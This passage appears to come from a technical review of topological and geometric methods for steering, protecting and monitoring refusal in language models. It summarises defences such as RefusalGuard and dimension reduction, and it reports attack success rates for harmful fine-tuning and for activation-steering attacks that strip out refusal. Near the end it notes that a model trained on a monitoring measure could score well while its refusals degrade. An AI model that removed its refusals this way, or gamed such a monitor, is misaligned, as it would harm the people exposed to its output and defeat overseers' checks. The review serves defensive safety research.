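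Question length may explain part of the result. If all H0 bars were equally long, the five longest would make up 50% of the total bar length for an 11-token question and 25% for a 21-token question. Clarifying a question often adds words, and none of the baselines used length alone.

The steering method works in four steps.

1. Compute the seven descriptors of a new question.
2. Find the training questions with the most similar descriptors, both among those where the model acknowledged the problem and among those it answered directly.
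3. Subtract the average activation of the directly answered questions from that of the others.
4. Add a multiple of this difference to the activations of every token at the same layer, in both the question and the reply.

The method uses topology only to select the examples, and the intervention is a difference of means. Jiang and colleagues tested it in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on questions the models had originally handled badly. On average, 51.15% of the new replies were acceptable, compared with 27.43% for a baseline that used one direction for all questions. The result for Qwen on AmbigQA varied widely between runs, with a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

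The baseline differed in more than topology. It used a principal component instead of a difference of means, and it changed only seven coordinates of each activation. A fairer control would change only how the examples are chosen, selecting them at random or by how similar their average activations are.

The judge model also accepted any abstention or request for clarification, whether or not it addressed the particular problem. A model that declined every question would score 100%, so the test cannot support the claim that the replies were tailored to each question.

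Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of the descriptors separate clear from ambiguous questions, provided that distances between tokens closely match distances between possible answers. The other conditions are also demanding. For example, suppose an ambiguous question has two groups of answers 10 apart, and questions have up to 21 tokens. The proof then guarantees only that the mean H0 bar is at least 10/20 = 0.5, before allowing for any mismatch between the two kinds of distance. The tokens of every clear question would have to connect at a scale below 0.5, a twentieth of the distance between the answer groups.

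A version for refusal could retrieve refused and answered harmful prompts with similar barcodes. It would have to beat simpler methods, such as the single direction in Xu's Dartmouth pilot.

### Protecting refusal directions during fine-tuning

RefusalGuard, the method of Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, tries to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small modules that edit activations at selected layers. At each of these layers, the researchers first find perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_k that span the original model's concept cone. If a module changes an activation by δ, the training loss is

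L = L_task + λ × average of Σ (b_j · δ)²

L_task is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is summed over the selected layers. If the only refusal direction is (1, 0), an edit of (0.3, 2) has a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, because the change of 2 in the other direction isn't penalized.

The penalty applies to the entire subspace that the cone spans and is the same whether an edit strengthens or weakens refusal, so it does not use the cone's shape. It also ignores edits perpendicular to this subspace, although these can still affect the refusal directions in later layers.

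Asif and Mohammadi Amiri fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B then succeeded 69% to 75% of the time on three tests with ordinary LoRA, compared with 0.9% to 2.0% with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on tests of maths, instruction-following and reasoning was 6.5 to 9 percentage points lower with RefusalGuard than with LoRA.

Someone who wanted to remove refusals would leave out the penalty, so the results with harmless training data matter more in practice. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the attack success rate was 33% to 38% with LoRA and 4.0% to 5.2% with RefusalGuard, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Fine-tuning on maths problems or general instructions gave similar results.

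The clearest test of the penalty varies λ and keeps the rest of the method the same.

| λ | Attack success rate | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 74.9% |

The original model's attack success rate was also 7%, so the strongest penalty prevented any measured increase but lowered utility by 3.2 points.

The 7% is well above the 0.9% to 2.0% in the main results for the same model, so the test conditions probably differed. In those results, 21% to 33% of the replies with RefusalGuard received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, which conflicts with an attack success rate of at most 2%. The researchers did not measure over-refusal, so part of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

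### Fine-tuning with fewer dimensions

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* proposes making refusal directions harder to exploit by reducing the number of dimensions. Its theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of rules can fit random labels. For linear rules on N examples in D dimensions, this complexity has an upper bound proportional to √(D/N). Halving D lowers the bound by only 29%, so the main evidence for the defence is experimental.

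One method applies a random projection to the queries and keys, the vectors that attention uses to compare tokens, in one attention head of every layer. The projection reduces them to 64 or 96 dimensions. The model then trains on harmful prompts paired with refusals. For each token of the refusal, the loss is

−(2/β) ln σ(βr), where r = ln(new probability / original probability)

and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). When the two probabilities are equal, the slope of this loss with respect to r is −1, the same as in ordinary training. As the new probability rises above the original one, the slope approaches zero. Training therefore keeps the model close to the original instead of making refusals ever more likely.

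The other method inserts a bottleneck that compresses activations between two layers and expands them again, for example from 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and back in Llama 2 7B. Its loss is L_refusal + αL_harmless. The first term trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and the second, weighted by α, trains it to answer harmless ones well.

The researchers then attacked the models by shifting activations along a difference-of-means refusal direction. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused.

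| | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Original model, attacked | 3% | 41% | 11% |
| Random projection, attacked | 94% | 90% | 89% |
| Same training without projection, attacked | 66% | 37% | 14% |
| Bottleneck, attacked | 95% | 82% | 23% |
| Same training without bottleneck, attacked | 55% | 0% | 8% |

The random projection protected all three models, and the extra refusal training explains only part of the gain. The bottleneck did little to protect Qwen2. The main experiments used a fixed method to find the direction, but an attacker with access to the activations could search for a better one.

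After the projection, the model could no longer answer many prompts about database queries, dialogue summaries or maths. The bottleneck model stayed close to the original on several such tests. Neither method fully blocked the opposite attack, which makes a model refuse harmless prompts. Under that attack, Llama 2 refused 63% of these prompts with the projection and 30% with the bottleneck.

### From a bar to a gradient

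Neither RefusalGuard nor the dimension-reducing methods compute a barcode. Training on a barcode directly requires knowing how each bar changes when the points move. *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes software that calculates this. The software uses the fact that every birth or death in a Vietoris–Rips barcode, apart from the H0 births at zero, is the distance between two particular points.

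If the edge that ends a finite H0 bar connects points x and y, the death is d = |x − y|, and its gradients are

∂d/∂x = (x − y)/d and ∂d/∂y = (y − x)/d

A loop's bar starts when the edge that closes the loop appears, and ends when the longest edge of the triangle that fills it appears. The bar therefore gives gradients to at most four points, and the gradient is zero for all the others. If the points are activations, backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight affects a loss, carries these gradients to the model's weights.

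Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues use losses of the form

E = Σ (d_i − b_i)^p × ((d_i + b_i)/2)^q

where b_i and d_i are the birth and death of bar i. The bars are in order from longest to shortest, and the sum leaves out as many of the longest as the researcher wants to keep. Leaving out the one endless H0 bar, with p = 1 and q = 0, gives the total length of the minimum spanning tree. Minimising it pulls the whole cloud together. Leaving out two bars instead would favour two clusters.

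In demonstrations, they used losses of this kind to rearrange 100 random points into clusters or rings. They also tried topological penalties on the coefficients of regression models and found some benefit, but they do not claim that these work better than other penalties. A related method by Chao Chen and colleagues penalises extra pieces of a classifier's decision boundary.

### Merging two refusal pieces

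Suppose the two squares from the persistent homology example are refused prompts about weapons and fraud. The longest finite H0 bar ends at d = 9, the gap between the squares. A loss that would merge them at a scale of 1 is

L = (d − 1)²

Two edges of length 9 cross the gap, and the algorithm has to choose one. If it chooses the edge from (1, 0) to (10, 0), the gradient is 2 × 8 × (−1, 0) = (−16, 0) at the first point and (16, 0) at the second. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves each point 0.16 towards the other, which shrinks the gap to 8.68 and leaves the remaining six points in place.

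The chosen edge is now the shortest across the gap, so the next step moves the same two corners again. This continues until each corner has moved about 2.94 and is as far from the rest of its own square as it is from the other corner. The longest bar is then 3.11, which is 65% shorter than at the start, but six of the eight points have not moved.

*Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026) identifies such sparse gradients as a general weakness that makes training slow and erratic. One remedy it describes is to average the gradients from many small subsamples. Another is to spread each gradient smoothly to nearby points. With a Gaussian weighting of width 1, the two nearest neighbours of a moving corner would move 61% as far and the opposite corner 37% as far, so the square would move more like a single object. Spreading works less well when all distances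 are similar, as they often are in high dimensions, because near and distant points then get similar weights.

Changing a language model's weights to move two activations also moves the others, perhaps including those of harmless prompts. If researchers already know which prompts concern weapons and which concern fraud, they could penalise the distance between the two groups' averages instead of using a topological loss. This gives every prompt a gradient and doesn't require computing a barcode. A topological loss is more useful when the groups are unknown or the target is a loop.

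### A loss on the refusal region

Merging two clusters of activations does not necessarily merge the parts of the refusal region that contain them. A loss on the refusal probability itself would be more direct. *Geometry-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) uses a comparable loss to generate geometric shapes in one piece. A network assigns a value f to every point in space, and the shape consists of the points where f is below a threshold a. The loss is

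L = Σ (a − f(x_i))²

where each x_i is the place at which a surplus piece would first join another piece if the threshold rose. Training lowers f there until the pieces connect.

For refusal, f could be 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. Suppose p is 0.9 at a weapons prompt, falls to 0.2 partway along a path to a fraud prompt, and rises to 0.95 at the end. Where p is 0.2, f is 0.8, so with a = 0.5 that point contributes (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09 to the loss, and training raises p there towards 0.5.

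Nobody appears to have tried this on a language model. Activation spaces are too large to cover with a grid, so researchers would have to work with paths or low-dimensional slices. They would also need to check which prompts produce activations near the dip. If those prompts are harmless, joining the two pieces would cause over-refusal.

### Computing cost and batch size

A batch of 32 activations has 4,960 possible triangles, and a batch of 256 has about 2.8 million. Computing one barcode is manageable at either size, but training would need a new one at every step.

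Small batches give unreliable barcodes. Suppose a batch contains 16 refused prompts, and 5% of all refused prompts belong to a separate piece. The chance that the batch contains no prompts from that piece is 0.95^16, or about 44%. The longest bar would then reflect an ordinary gap within the main piece, and training would shorten that gap instead. Larger batches reduce this problem but require more memory, because backpropagation stores intermediate results for every prompt.

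Carrière and colleagues review proofs that gradient descent on such losses converges under suitable conditions, but only to a point where the loss stops improving. The shape at that point may not have the desired number of pieces.

### Better shape without better behaviour

Training could lower the merging loss without changing what the model refuses. The simplest way is to shrink the activations, which shortens every bar but leaves their arrangement the same. Many language models rescale activations before each attention and MLP step, so later layers could largely undo the shrinking. Dividing the bar's length by the average length of the activations would stop shrinking from lowering the loss, but it would not prevent the stretched corners in the earlier example.

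The model could also merge the clusters by discarding the information that distinguishes weapons from fraud. This would simplify the refusal point cloud but might worsen the model's answers to legitimate questions on both subjects. Training would have to combine the topological loss with ordinary losses for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, much as bottleneck training does.

Preserving a barcode does not guarantee safety either. Carrière and colleagues describe losses that keep a barcode close to a target, which a developer might use to protect the shape of a refusal point cloud during fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning moved all the refused activations by the same amount and in the same direction into the region of compliance, the distances between them would not change. The barcode would therefore stay the same, even though the model would no longer refuse any of the prompts.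 RefusalGuard's penalty would at least apply to any part of that movement along the refusal directions.

A convincing experiment would compare three models trained on the same data, one with the topological loss, one with a simple penalty on distances, and one with neither. It would measure each model's rates of refusal and over-refusal on new prompts. If the topological loss improved the barcode but not these rates, it would have no value for safety training.

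### Choosing prompts and checking checkpoints

No AI laboratory appears to have publicly described using topological measures in safety training. Shape measurements could still be useful outside a training loss.

Developers could use shape measurements to look for gaps in the training data. The longest edges of a minimum spanning tree mark gaps between groups of refused prompts. They could write or collect prompts that fall in those gaps, check the model's replies, and add corrected examples to the training data. These would pair harmful prompts that the model answered with refusals, and harmless prompts that it refused with good answers.

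Prompts that fall in a gap are hard to find. In the earlier noisy square, two corners are about 22.6 apart, so their midpoint is 11.3 from each. Another point with the same kind of noise would typically be about 19.6 from that midpoint, farther than either corner. Searching within a few directions that matter for refusal may work better than searching the full space. The distance from each candidate to its nearest training prompt is a simpler measure of coverage, so a barcode is worth computing only if using it leads to better prompts than using this distance.

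Developers could also measure shape at each checkpoint to detect a loss of refusal. This needs only one pass through the model per prompt, with no replies to generate or judge. The cone alignment that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tracked suggests how early a warning might come. After 100 of 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, alignment had fallen from 0.91 to 0.85 (21% of its eventual fall), and the attack success rate had risen from 7% to 11% (12% of its eventual rise). After 400 steps, alignment had gone through 64% of its fall and the attack success rate 47% of its rise. Alignment therefore changed slightly earlier in relative terms, but the result comes from one model, and the measure is geometric rather than topological.

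An alarm based on barcodes would be harder to set because barcodes change rapidly at the start of fine-tuning regardless of the training data, so a fixed limit on their rate of change could trigger it in every run. Developers would need a baseline from earlier runs that left the same model's refusals intact. They would also need to keep the monitoring measure out of the training loss, since a model trained to score well on it could do so while its refusals got worse.
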